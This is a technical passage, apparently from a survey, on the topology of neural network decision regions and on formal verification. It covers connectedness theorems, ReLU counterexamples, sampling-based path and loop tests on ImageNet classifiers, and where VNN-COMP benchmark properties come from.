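Ordinary activation patterns contain too little information because they record only whether each neuron is on or off. Masden constructed two networks, each with two inputs and four hidden neurons, that produce exactly the same 17 combinations of neuron states and labels, but only one has a bounded decision boundary. Recording the zeros also makes the method less sensitive to rounding. The equations the program solves determine which signs are zero, and a tiny error in a vertex's position won't change the other signs unless the cells are tiny too.

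The running time grows polynomially with the number of hidden neurons but exponentially with the number of inputs. For a first layer of 800 neurons, step 1 finds up to 319,600 vertices if the network has two inputs, and up to about 10³³ if it has the 784 inputs of a small digit image.

The experiments therefore used two to four inputs. Masden generated 50 random networks for each architecture, with one or two hidden layers, and computed the exact Betti numbers of their decision boundaries. Most boundaries had a single unbounded piece. With one hidden layer, no boundary had more than three unbounded pieces. With two hidden layers, the maximum was 5 for two inputs, 7 for three and 12 for four. Bounded pieces were rare. Networks with one hidden layer of 15 neurons averaged 0.16 bounded pieces with two inputs and 0.02 with four.

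These networks were untrained, so the figures don't describe the results of training. For larger networks, Masden suggests computing low-dimensional slices of the boundary. A slice isn't enough to determine whether the whole region is connected, because two pieces that look separate in the slice may join outside it.

### Connected regions from the architecture alone

Some topological facts follow from a network's architecture, however many inputs it has. Quynh Nguyen and colleagues proved in 2018 that certain networks always have connected decision regions. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, restate the theorem with these conditions:

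- The first hidden layer is as wide as the input, and no later layer is wider than the one before it.
- Every weight matrix has full rank, so no layer loses more dimensions than its width requires.
- The activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and its outputs cover all real numbers.

We can see why by working backwards from the output. The score vectors for which label k wins satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set. Because the last layer's matrix has full rank and the layer is no wider than its input, every score vector is produced by some input to that layer, and the inputs that produce the same score vector form a point, a line or a higher-dimensional flat. The inputs that produce a connected set of score vectors are therefore connected too. Undoing the activation function also preserves connectedness, because the function has a continuous inverse.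 Repeating these two steps through the earlier layers leads back to the input space and shows that the decision region is connected.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero, meets the condition on activations. Plain ReLU doesn't meet it, because it is flat for negative values and never returns a negative number. The preimage of a set under ReLU depends only on the part of the set without negative coordinates, and that part may be in several pieces even if the whole set is connected.

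Nguyen and colleagues had left open whether the theorem still holds for ReLU, and Beise and colleagues found a counterexample. A simplified version has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁), a₂ = ReLU(x₂)
u = ReLU(2 − a₁ + a₂), v = ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂)

The network accepts an input if u − 4v is less than 0.5. It accepts the origin, where u = 2 and v = 1, and (2, 0), where both are 0. The bent line a₁ + a₂ = 1 runs between these two points. It comes up from below to (1, 0), crosses diagonally to (0, 1) and continues left indefinitely. On this line, v = 0 and u = 3 − 2a₁, which is at least 1, so the network rejects every input there. Any path from the origin to (2, 0) must cross the line, which proves that the accepted region is disconnected.

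Beise and colleagues also proved a weaker result that does cover ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every piece of every decision region is unbounded, so the network can't have an island of one label surrounded by another. The network for s has two inputs and four hidden neurons, and the region where s(x) is below 0.5 is such an island, a small diamond around the origin. No ReLU network with only two neurons per layer could have the same region, however deep it was.

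These theorems apply to the entire input space, but valid images occupy only a box within it. A region can be connected as a whole but split into several pieces inside the box. Beise and colleagues describe a network whose decision region includes two separate corners of a square and connects them only outside the square, and they note that the construction also works with leaky ReLU. The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues therefore doesn't guarantee a path between two images that passes only through valid images.

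The restriction on islands may also matter little for ordinary tasks. When Beise and colleagues trained ReLU networks of different widths on MNIST digits, they saw no critical change in accuracy at a width of 784, the number of inputs.

### How many pieces and holes can a network produce?

Wider networks can have islands, and depth lets their number grow very quickly. Consider a function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half:

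h(t) = 2 ReLU(t) − 4 ReLU(t − 0.5)

The tent function rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0. A layer of four neurons can apply it to both coordinates of a square, folding the square so that its four quarters land on top of each other. A second layer folds the result again. If the network accepts an input when its two folded coordinates add up to at least 1.5, one folding layer gives a single diamond in the middle of the square, two layers give 4 separate diamonds, and three give 16. The diamonds are like the holes made by folding a sheet of paper several times, cutting off one corner and unfolding it.

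Eleven such layers use 44 neurons and produce 1,048,576 separate pieces. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each linear cell contributes at most one piece. By the earlier formula for the maximum number of cells, such a network would need at least 1,448 neurons to produce as many pieces.

Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use folding to establish limits for each Betti number separately. Consider networks with d inputs, hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L and one output. If the last hidden layer has at least 4d neurons, some choice of weights gives a region whose Betti numbers are at least proportional to:

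b₀: Mᵈ · n_L
bₖ: Mᵏ · n_L, for k from 1 to d − 1

Here M is the product of 2⌊nₗ/(2d)⌋ over all hidden layers except the last, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two inputs and layers of eight neurons, each extra layer multiplies M and the number of holes by 4, and the number of pieces by 16. The result proves a conjecture by Guss and Salakhutdinov about the number of pieces and extends it to holes of every dimension.

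The Betti numbers also have upper limits. Both b₀ and b_{d−1} grow at most in proportion to (n₁ · n₂ · … · n_L)ᵈ, and those in between grow at most in proportion to the same product raised to the power d². At a fixed depth, these limits are polynomial in the widths, so exponential growth requires more layers. Two hidden layers can still reach any chosen Betti numbers if they are wide enough.

Ergen and Grillo choose the weights by hand, though they also show that small changes to those weights leave the Betti numbers unchanged. This doesn't establish whether training ever finds such weights, and the boundaries of Masden's random networks were far simpler than the upper limits allow. Those limits are usually too loose to prove anything useful about a particular network, since they might only rule out a trillion holes when the requirement is to have none.

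### The difficulty of proving that a network is one-to-one

A network is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. An injective continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a continuous inverse on its outputs. This makes it a *homeomorphism* onto its outputs, so it preserves the set's topology.

The hidden layer of the two-neuron network isn't injective, because both neurons output 0 for every input in a quarter of the square. The hidden layer of s is injective, since we can recover x₁ as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) and x₂ in the same way. A falsifier can refute injectivity by finding two different inputs with the same output.

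Deciding injectivity for networks of any depth is at least as hard as ordinary verification. To see why, suppose we want to prove that the output of a ReLU network g is at least 1 throughout a box. Add an input t between 0 and 1 and build a larger network:

F(x, t) = (x, t − ReLU(t − g(x)))

The second part equals the smaller of t and g(x). If g(x) is at least 1 everywhere, F returns its inputs unchanged and is injective. If g(x) is below 1 for some x, then every t between g(x) and 1 gives the same output at that x, and F isn't injective. A fast test for injectivity would therefore be a fast verifier, and the encoding of 3-SAT described earlier implies that no known verifier is fast for every network. Using a topological fact to simplify a safety check only helps if the fact is easy to prove for that network.

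### Checking only the boundary of the input set

Some networks are homeomorphisms by design. In a *neural ODE*, for example, the input is the starting point of a path that follows a differential equation, and the output is the path's endpoint. Paths that start apart never merge, so running the equation backwards recovers the input.

*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses homeomorphisms to shorten proofs that every input in a set X gives an output in a safe set S. A homeomorphism between sets of the same dimension maps boundary to boundary and interior to interior. If the network is such a map on X, and S is convex and contains the outputs of X's boundary, then S must also contain the outputs of X's interior, so the verifier only has to check the boundary.

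Liang and colleagues require only that S be simply connected, which is enough with two outputs but not with three. For example, a thick hollow shell is simply connected, but it can contain the surface of a ball without containing the ball's centre. This problem doesn't affect their examples, which use boxes, because boxes are convex.

One example is a network with two inputs, two outputs and five hidden neurons. Interval bounds were too loose to prove the property in one step, so the authors cut the input set into pieces. Proving the property took 10,000 pieces for the whole square but only 400 for its four edges. They reported similar savings for two larger networks:

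| Network | Whole input set | Boundary only |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE with two inputs | 49 pieces, 671 seconds | 16 pieces, 221 seconds |
| Ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, two inputs | 64 pieces, 0.74 seconds | 20 pieces, 0.06 seconds |

The saving shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If we cut each side of an n-dimensional box into k parts, the whole box has kⁿ pieces and its surface has 2n · kⁿ⁻¹. The surface has fewer pieces only if k is greater than 2n, which means more than 4 parts per side in two dimensions and more than 1,568 in 784 dimensions.

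For networks without a built-in guarantee, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to check that the determinant of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) is never zero. This shows that the network is invertible near each input, but not that it is injective, because different inputs could still map to the same output. The boundary check is still valid because it only requires that no interior input map to the edge of the output set, which a non-zero determinant ensures.

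If the determinant test fails on part of the input set, the verifier can discard the interior areas where the test succeeds and check the rest. For one network, the input square was divided into 40,000 small squares. The test succeeded on 31,473 of them, and the verifier had to check 9,071, including some that passed but touched the edge of the input square. On another network, discarding just over half of the input set reduced the reported time only from 0.052 to 0.046 seconds.

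The determinant test needs smooth activation functions and equal numbers of inputs and outputs, which excludes a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, replace the homeomorphism with an *open map*, a function that sends open sets to open sets. An open map sends every interior input to the interior of the output set. It may send some boundary inputs there too, but the boundary of the output set still comes only from boundary inputs, so checking those is enough.

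A network is an open map if no layer is wider than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function is continuous and strictly monotonic. The conditions for connected decision regions are the same, except that they also require the activation's outputs to cover all real numbers, which rules out sigmoid and tanh. Computing the rank of each matrix is much easier than bounding a determinant over a set. The method can also start partway through a network. In a network with layers of 2, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, only the step from the first layer to the second increases the width, so Liang and colleagues propagated the eight faces of the four-dimensional box that encloses the first hidden layer's values. The two output ranges were 5 and 10 per cent narrower than those from ordinary interval bounds.

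Narrow ReLU networks have a related property, even though ReLU isn't strictly monotonic. Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020) show in *Topological properties of basins of attraction* that if a ReLU network has one output and no layer wider than its input, its highest and lowest outputs on a bounded set occur on the set's boundary.

The two-neuron network meets these conditions, so we can prove that y is at most 2.5 by checking the four edges of the square. On the right edge, neither sum is negative, and y is 2. On the top and bottom edges, one neuron is on and the other is off, so y = x₁ + 1, which is at most 2. On the left edge, both neurons are off and y is 0. No edge requires splitting a neuron, whereas branch and bound on the whole square ended with three cases.

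The same result applies to local robustness, because the difference between two labels' scores is a single output. For a digit classifier with no layer wider than 784 neurons, a verifier could check the surface of the ℓ∞ ball instead of the whole ball. That surface has 1,568 faces, and each face fixes only one of the 784 pixels, so proving the property on a single face can be almost as hard as proving it on the whole ball.

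## What can samples show about the topology of large classifiers?

Masden's exact computations covered networks with two to four inputs. A classifier for 224 × 224 colour images has 150,528 inputs, so researchers study large image classifiers by checking the predicted labels at sample points instead.

### Joining two images with a path

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, tested whether the decision regions of CaffeNet, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, are connected. Their program takes two images with the same label and works as follows:

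1. It averages the two images to get their midpoint.
2. If the midpoint has a different label, the program moves it to the nearest point it can find with the right one.
3. It checks the labels at closely spaced points on the two segments that join the midpoint to the images.
4. If any label is wrong, it repeats the procedure on each half of the path.

For example, suppose label B fills a disc of radius 0.1 around the origin and every other point in the plane has label A. The segment from (−1, 0.09) to (1, 0.09) crosses the disc, and its midpoint (0, 0.09) has label B. Moving the midpoint to (0, 0.11) gives a path that has label A throughout, because both new segments miss the disc. The new path is only 0.02 per cent longer than the straight one.

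Fawzi and colleagues tested three kinds of image pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. The first image was always an ordinary photograph. The second was another photograph, a photograph of something else that an adversarial attack had pushed into the region, or random noise pushed into it the same way. They report finding a path for every pair. The paths had ten intermediate points on average and were about 0.01 per cent longer than a straight line. Results were similar for three other networks.

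However, the regions are not convex. A random blend of two images from a region kept their label about 80 per cent of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

Adjacent samples on each path were separated by about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images, so the sampling could miss a thinner strip of another label. In a 2017 preprint, Fawzi and colleagues wrote that a path "always exists". In the 2018 version, they wrote that "evidence hints" at one and conceded that the method gives no formal certificate. They argued that the sampling is still conservative, especially when the training method limits how sharply the boundary can bend.

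The choice of pairs leaves a larger gap. Suppose each region had a separate island containing one in 10,000 of its photographs. Only about one random pair in 5,000 would have one image on the island and the other off it. A sample of 1,000 pairs would therefore include no such pair about 82 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear how much connectedness results from training. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) reports similar paths in the trained classifier GoogLeNet. It also reports a four-segment path between two synthetic inputs in an untrained network with random weights. The network gave the label a probability above 99.9 per cent along the whole path.

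Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that high dimension makes such paths likely. If we cut the input space into small cubes and label each one at random, cubes with the same label join up more easily when each cube has more neighbours. A square in the plane shares edges with four others, whereas a cube in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR photographs shares faces with 6,144. They acknowledge that the labels of neighbouring cubes are not independent, and they offer only a proof sketch.

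### Filling a loop with a surface

A single path can't show whether a region has a hole. In the disc example, a second path from (−1, 0.09) to (1, 0.09) could pass below the disc through (0, −0.11). Together, the two paths would form a loop around the disc that no surface within the region of label A can fill.

Swaminathan and Akgün look for such surfaces in image classifiers. Each test starts with four images that have the same predicted label. The path method of Fawzi and colleagues joins them into a closed loop, which stays fixed while the program tries to fill it:

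1. The program makes a four-cornered patch by blending the four images. At position (u, v), with both numbers between 0 and 1, their weights are (1 − u)(1 − v), u(1 − v), (1 − u)v and uv.
2. It checks the labels on a grid of points across the patch and accepts the patch if they are all correct.
3. Otherwise, it cuts the patch into four. The new corners inside the loop start as averages of the old ones. If a new corner has the wrong label, the program follows the classifier's gradient to move it back into the region.
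4. It repeats the check on each smaller patch. If a patch's corners have the right label and are no more than half a grey level apart, the program accepts the patch without checking its interior.

Digital photographs store each colour value as one of 256 levels. Two images that differ by one level in every value are one *grey level* apart. The program stops after 14 rounds of cutting. The loop counts as filled if every patch has passed one of the two tests by then, and as unresolved otherwise.

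Swaminathan and Akgün tested six ImageNet classifiers, with one loop for each of the 1,000 labels. The program filled all 6,000 loops and never needed more than ten rounds.

| Classifier | Loops filled | Filled by the first patch | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
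| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,197 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The total includes 61 loops that the researchers completed after the first run. They used substitute images for 37 of these because some of the original images were unusable. The number of patches is a poor measure of a region's complexity because it can depend on the order in which the images are joined. For about one label in five in two of the classifiers, joining the same four images in a different order changed whether the first patch was enough.

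A second experiment compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. An untrained network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each label's average score before choosing the highest. The program filled all 2,000 loops for the trained networks and 877 of 1,520 for the adjusted untrained ones. On average, about 82 per cent of the points sampled on the first patch already had the right label in the trained networks, and about 7 per cent did in the untrained ones. Training may explain much of this difference, but the adjustment also changed the decision regions, and the two groups of networks used different images.

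### What do filled and unresolved loops show?

To check that the program could fail when it should, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with a known hole. The region is a ring in two coordinates, and the other 3,070 coordinates can take any value. A loop around the hole therefore has no filling, despite the high dimension.

With a hole of radius 12 grey levels, the program left the loop unresolved, with 14,732 patches remaining at the limit. A loop that didn't go around the hole needed only one patch. The program also left the original loop unresolved at radii of 4, 1 and 0.5 grey levels, but at 0.25 and below it wrongly reported the loop as filled. These results apply only to this region and this loop, so they don't establish the smallest hole the method could detect in a trained classifier.

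A filled loop is therefore evidence only at a stated resolution. Changing every value of an ImageNet photograph by half a grey level moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.76, if each value runs from 0 to 1. This is more than five times the radius of 36/255 that LipNeXt used for its robustness certificates, so a patch that passes by size alone could contain a region with another label.

In a closer check of two filled loops, the classifier gave the wrong label at 6 of 8,450 points, all within patches that the program had accepted because they were small enough. Those six points prove that the surface containing them leaves the region, although a slightly different surface might not. Finer resolution is possible but takes much more computation. On 112 loops that the program filled at every resolution tested, reducing the size limit from 1 grey level to 0.125 increased the average number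 of patches about 36-fold.

The 643 unresolved loops in the random networks don't prove that those networks' regions have holes, because another series of surfaces or more rounds of cutting might still fill the loops. The researchers know that the artificial region has a hole because they built it with one.

Even a perfect surface for every tested loop wouldn't prove that a region is simply connected. The tests used the first four suitable images for each ImageNet label, so the results provide little evidence about parts of the region far from such images.

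### Exact checks along a line segment

For piecewise linear networks, a program can check every point on a path rather than just a sample of them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes ExactLine, which divides a line segment into pieces on which the network is linear.

Along a segment, the sum entering a first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate, so it can change sign only once. If the sum is a at the start and b at the end, and a and b have opposite signs, it reaches zero at a fraction a/(a − b) of the way along. ExactLine cuts the segment at all such points and repeats the calculation for the next layer on each piece. On a final piece, the difference between any two scores also changes at a constant rate, so a label with the highest score at both ends has the highest score everywhere in between.

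Suppose a classifier accepts an input if s(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|, the function from earlier sections, is at least 0.5. On the segment from (−1, 0.49) to (1, 0.49), the only cut is at (0, 0.49), where s is 0.49. The classifier rejects the inputs in a gap 0.02 wide around that point. A test with 26 evenly spaced samples would miss the gap, because the nearest samples have s = 0.53. On the segment from (−1, 0.6) to (1, 0.6), s is 1.6 at both ends and 0.6 at the cut, and these three values are enough to prove that the classifier accepts every point on the segment.

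Sotoudeh and Thakur found a similar gap in an ACAS Xu aircraft network. Over one range of distances to an intruder, the network advised a weak left turn except in one interval, where it advised a strong one. Their evenly spaced samples missed that interval.

Applying ExactLine to every segment of a path found by Fawzi and colleagues' method could prove that the two images lie in the same connected component of the region. Segments between a black image and a CIFAR-10 photograph had about 2,600 to 14,100 linear pieces on average, depending on the network, and ExactLine took seconds. On large ImageNet networks it took more than an hour, mainly because of large max-pooling layers. Rounding can also slightly shift the computed boundaries between linear pieces.

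The method doesn't cover ViT-B/16 or Swin-T, which aren't piecewise linear. Proving that a surface stays in the region would require a two-dimensional version, and Sotoudeh and Thakur left higher-dimensional versions to future work.

### Estimating the boundary's topology from labelled samples

Each path tests only one pair of points, and each surface only one loop. Persistent homology estimates the Betti numbers of a whole shape by joining sample points that lie within a set distance of each other, then gradually increasing that distance. But ordinary samples don't lie on the decision boundary, and the shape of each class can differ from the shape of the boundary between them.

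Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, use the labels to find the boundary. Their *labelled Čech complex* keeps only the points of one class that lie close to a point of the other. They analyse it mathematically but consider it too computationally demanding to construct.

Their practical version, the *labelled Vietoris–Rips complex*, first links points with different labels that lie within a chosen distance of each other. It then links points with the same label if they share a neighbour from the other class, and fills in every triangle whose three sides are present. These triangles form a band along the boundary.

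A single distance may not suit the whole boundary. In one test, the true boundary consisted of two circles of different sizes (b₀ = 2 and b₁ = 2), with denser samples around the smaller one. The basic version didn't give the correct numbers at any single distance. A second version, which adjusts the distance to the local density of samples, recovered both over a range of scales.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also applied the method to networks that each distinguish two kinds of image, using about 1,000 test images per class and the network's predicted labels. They measured complexity by adding up the numbers of pieces and loops over all scales. For handwritten 0s and 4s, the total was 479 whether they used the network's labels or the true ones.

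This agreement is weak evidence about the network's boundary. The method uses only the test images and their labels, so two networks that label those images alike get the same result, even if their boundaries differ greatly between the images. The digit networks labelled more than 99 per cent of the images correctly, so their results could hardly differ from those for the true labels.

### How many samples would be enough?

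Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that enough samples near the boundary do recover its topology with high probability. The samples must be dense compared with the boundary's sharpest bends and narrowest gaps. To estimate the number, divide the space along the boundary into N cells on each side. If each cell contains a share p of all inputs, the chance that any cell stays empty is at most δ when the number of samples n satisfies:

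n ≥ (1/p) · ln(2N/δ)

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and the boundary is a straight line across the middle. With cells of side 0.1, N is 10 and p is 0.01, so about 600 samples are enough for a 95 per cent chance of success. With three inputs, the square becomes a cube, the boundary becomes a plane with 100 cells on each side of it, and the number of samples rises to about 8,300. With ten inputs, it is about 240 billion. Digit images have 784 inputs, for which the formula gives more than 10⁷⁸⁴.

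Real images occupy only a small part of the input space, which may make the problem easier. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) shows that the number of samples needed to recover a shape's topology often doesn't depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. This result doesn't help much with a decision boundary in the full input space, because the boundary has only one dimension fewer than that space. It helps more with the part of the boundary near the data, if the data lie close to a low-dimensional shape.

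Noise can also make a shape harder to detect, especially in high dimensions. Suppose we sample points from a circle of radius 1 and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every coordinate. In two dimensions, samples from the same spot on the circle are typically about 0.6 apart, and samples from opposite sides are about 2.1 apart. In 50 dimensions, the distances are about 3 and 3.6, so the circle is much harder to recognise.

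*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) reports that persistent homology cannot distinguish a noisy circle's loop from false loops in 50 dimensions. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) proves that persistent homology becomes unreliable when samples are few and the noise is high-dimensional. It also finds that reducing the data to their main directions of variation can help.

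Another response is to choose the samples more carefully. *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (2020) starts with unlabelled points and selects which ones to label, so that fewer labels go to points far from the boundary. This helps most when people have to supply the labels. For a trained network, labelling a point takes only one run, and finding inputs near every part of the boundary is harder.

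## Why is the property usually fixed before the check begins?

In almost every example so far, a person stated the property and a program then checked it. Smith and colleagues consider this typical of research on verification and falsification, which they say seldom deals with how to define properties. They support this with only two citations, one to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

Two recent papers define the verification problem with the property already given. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes specifications as formulas that express "users' desired properties", and defines the problem as deciding whether a given network meets a given specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses almost the same definition. Because the specification is part of the input, a researcher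 can solve the problem without asking where the specification came from.

Researchers can define a kind of property, such as local robustness or the equivalence of two networks, without specifying the exact property that a particular network should have. Somebody still has to decide which inputs to cover, what radius to use and how much the output may change, even though Cordeiro and colleagues write that the problem of defining properties has received "substantial attention". Smith and colleagues want to base such decisions on the dataset.

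### Where the competition's properties come from

The 2025 verification competition, VNN-COMP, had 25 benchmarks, and Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the designers' descriptions of 22 of them. The table groups those 22 benchmarks by where their properties came from.

| Origin of the property | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball around a data point | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, VGGNet-16, Traffic Signs, YOLO, CORA | 7 |
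| Another kind of neighbourhood around a data point | safeNLP, MetaRoom, Distribution Shift | 3 |
| Engineering requirement | ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, ML4ACOPF, cGAN | 4 |
| Control theory | LSNC-ReLU, Cersyve | 2 |
| Comparison with another model | LinearizeNN | 1 |
| Invented to test verifiers | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench | 3 |
| More than one origin | Collins RUL, Relusplitter | 2 |

The grouping involves some judgement. The description of CORA, for example, states only that no image in a given input set may get the wrong label, which suggests a norm ball but doesn't strictly imply one.

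The less regular neighbourhoods take more work to construct. safeNLP tests networks that classify sentences. It constructs each neighbourhood by rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, turning every version into a list of 30 numbers, and taking the smallest box that contains them all. The network must give the same label throughout the box. MetaRoom constructs its neighbourhoods by calculating how much each pixel could change during a tiny camera movement.

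Engineering requirements depend on what the network is for. In ML4ACOPF, a network predicts settings for an electricity grid, and the predictions must come close to satisfying the grid's constraints. For example, power must balance at every junction, and no line may carry more than its limit. In cGAN, an image generator receives a distance and must produce a picture of a vehicle that a second network estimates to be at about that distance.

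LSNC-ReLU uses a standard method from control theory to prove that a system settles down. The method is to find a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling. Cersyve requires that a system starting in a certain set of safe states never leave it.

None of the 22 benchmarks tests whether two neural networks are equivalent. LinearizeNN comes closest. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the steering commands must stay within a margin of those from a set of linear models.

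Ten of the 22 benchmarks therefore start from a data point, and both mixed benchmarks also include properties that do. This agrees with *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which names adversarial robustness as the most studied property in the field. Each benchmark counts once here, although safeNLP has 1,080 instances and ACAS Xu has 186.

None of the 22 has a requirement determined by the shape of a whole dataset. That supports Smith and colleagues, but a contest between tools is where one would most expect fixed properties, because designers have to submit finished specifications and so cannot include a property that the tool must work out itself.

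### Written requirements and solvable formulas

Neural network verification took its approach from software verification, which starts from a written requirement. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a report on research directions, says that verification requires "a precise formal statement of the expected system behavior". Likewise, in safety certification, a manufacturer must show an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, that its product meets a set of high-level requirements (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018).

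According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the field began with networks that control autonomous systems, which are well suited to written requirements. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sensor reading, unlike a pixel, has a clear physical meaning. An engineer can therefore say which readings are dangerous. The engineer also doesn't have to choose the best action for every situation. When an intruder is dangerously close, an ACAS Xu network may advise a weak or strong turn in either direction, as long as it doesn't advise "clear of conflict".

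A written rule can also guide training. Flinkow and colleagues note that networks often fail to learn safety rules from data alone, so they train a network to minimise:

λ × (prediction error) + (1 − λ) × (worst violation found)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and satisfying the rule. At each step, gradient ascent searches for the worst violation among the inputs the rule covers. This method needs the rule before training begins.

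A verifier also needs the rule as a formula. A solver searches for an input x that satisfies P(x) but not Q(f(x)), so it must have P and Q in a form it can process. VNN-COMP's standard form is VNN-LIB, a language for combinations of linear inequalities. The network comes in a separate ONNX file. The VNN-LIB file used in 2025 lists limits on numbered inputs and outputs, and doesn't refer to the network or a dataset.

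The VNN-LIB format restricts which properties designers can state directly. For example, it doesn't support the sines and cosines in the constraints on an electricity grid. ML4ACOPF therefore adds layers to the network that calculate how much each constraint is violated, so the specification only has to limit those numbers. In LinearizeNN, the permitted output depends on the input, so an added connection copies the inputs to the output layer, where the specification can refer to them.

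### Comparing tools

Fixing the property lets researchers compare tools fairly, because every tool receives the same network, specification and time limit. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether anyone would want the network to have the property. TLL Verify Bench, for example, samples a network's outputs and chooses a random output limit that is about as likely to lie inside the network's output range as outside it.

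Even realistic requirements may contain numbers chosen for the contest. The ML4ACOPF team took its constraints from power engineering, but adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted violation by testing whether gradient search could easily find a counterexample. A grid operator would have to base the permitted violation on what the grid can withstand. A proof for this benchmark is therefore better evidence of the verifier's ability than of the grid's safety.

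According to the VNN-COMP website, tool developers vote on the benchmarks. This may also favour properties that existing tools can handle.

### What local robustness takes from the data

For perception tasks, nobody can write down the intended function. Huang and colleagues define an error as an input to which the network and a human give different labels. A person can't label infinitely many inputs, so researchers make the simplifying assumption that a person would give the same label to every input within a small distance of a labelled example. The property can then use the example's label in place of human judgement.

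Data and people supply different parts of this property:

| Part of the property | Source |
|---|---|
| Centre of the ball | A data point |
| Required label | The label of that data point |
| Measure of distance | A person's choice |
| Radius | A person's choice |
| Rule that the label must not change | A person's choice |

The Traffic Signs benchmark uses three randomly selected test images for each of three networks and combines each image with five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), which gives 45 specifications. The images don't determine which radius is right. If a network passes at radius 5 and fails at radius 10, someone still has to decide whether that is good enough.

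The version of local robustness that only limits how much the scores change depends even less on the data, because it needs no label. If a network labels a picture of a 7 as a 1 and its scores barely change within the ball, it satisfies this version but fails the one that requires the label 7.

People can also write partial requirements for images. Flinkow and colleagues describe a rule for CIFAR-100 that groups the labels baby, boy, girl, man and woman. During training, the rule makes mistaking a man for a boy less serious than mistaking him for a bicycle. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* recommends research on partial specifications, which state conditions a correct network must meet without fully defining correctness.

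### Should the requirement be independent?

A property derived from the training data can have the same gaps and errors as the data. For example, if the training data for a collision avoidance network contained no intruders directly ahead, the property might leave out this case, which the ACAS Xu engineers covered with a specific rule. Such gaps are hard to avoid because a training set may not cover a high-dimensional input space, as Huang and colleagues warn. If many photographs of stop signs were labeled "speed limit", a property derived from them might require the network to repeat the mistake.

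Local robustness can have this problem too, because a wrong label at the centre of a ball produces a wrong requirement for the whole ball. Huang and colleagues set labelling errors aside because they consider them part of the error that no classifier can avoid. That is reasonable when comparing a network with the best possible network of the same design, but a user would still suffer the consequences of a wrong label.

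A property derived from the trained network may only describe what the network does. For example, the two-neuron network from earlier sections never returns more than 2 on its input square. A program could derive the property "y is at most 2" from the network and then prove it, but we couldn't learn from the proof whether 2 is too high.

Such a property can still be useful. In LinearizeNN, the linear models approximate the aircraft controller. If the controller always stays close to them, engineers can study the simpler models instead. They still need a separate requirement to decide whether the aircraft steers safely.

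Huang and colleagues nevertheless suggest obtaining specifications from the training data, since a network learns from samples rather than a written description. They propose studying how the samples spread through the input space, but they mention this only as a possible direction and don't develop a method. They want a common language for stating properties of neural networks, and they think that a lack of specifications is holding it back. They observe that researchers state each property in a different way and develop separate methods to check it. For software whose parts run at the same time, temporal logics already provide a common language for statements such as "every request eventually receives an answer".

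Fixing a property in advance doesn't guarantee that anyone chose it for a good reason. People may choose a distance measure because it simplifies the calculation, or a radius because it makes a benchmark suitably difficult. A property derived from data could at least reflect the task, and it might cover cases for which nobody can write a rule. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* recommends trying to infer short specifications from a model's behaviour. An engineer could read a short specification and reject it if it were wrong, which would restore some of the property's independence from the model.

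The requirement can also come from a second network. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training *specification networks* to recognise things that people can't define in a formula. For example, one network might detect stop signs, and the property would be that a driving network must slow down whenever the detector reports one. The paper recommends using a different architecture for the specification network, which should make the two networks less likely to share the same mistakes. It also suggests that regulators could supply specification networks as official references.

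A proof of this property would be only as useful as the detector. If the detector missed a stop sign, the driving network could take the car past it without violating the property.

### Languages for richer specifications

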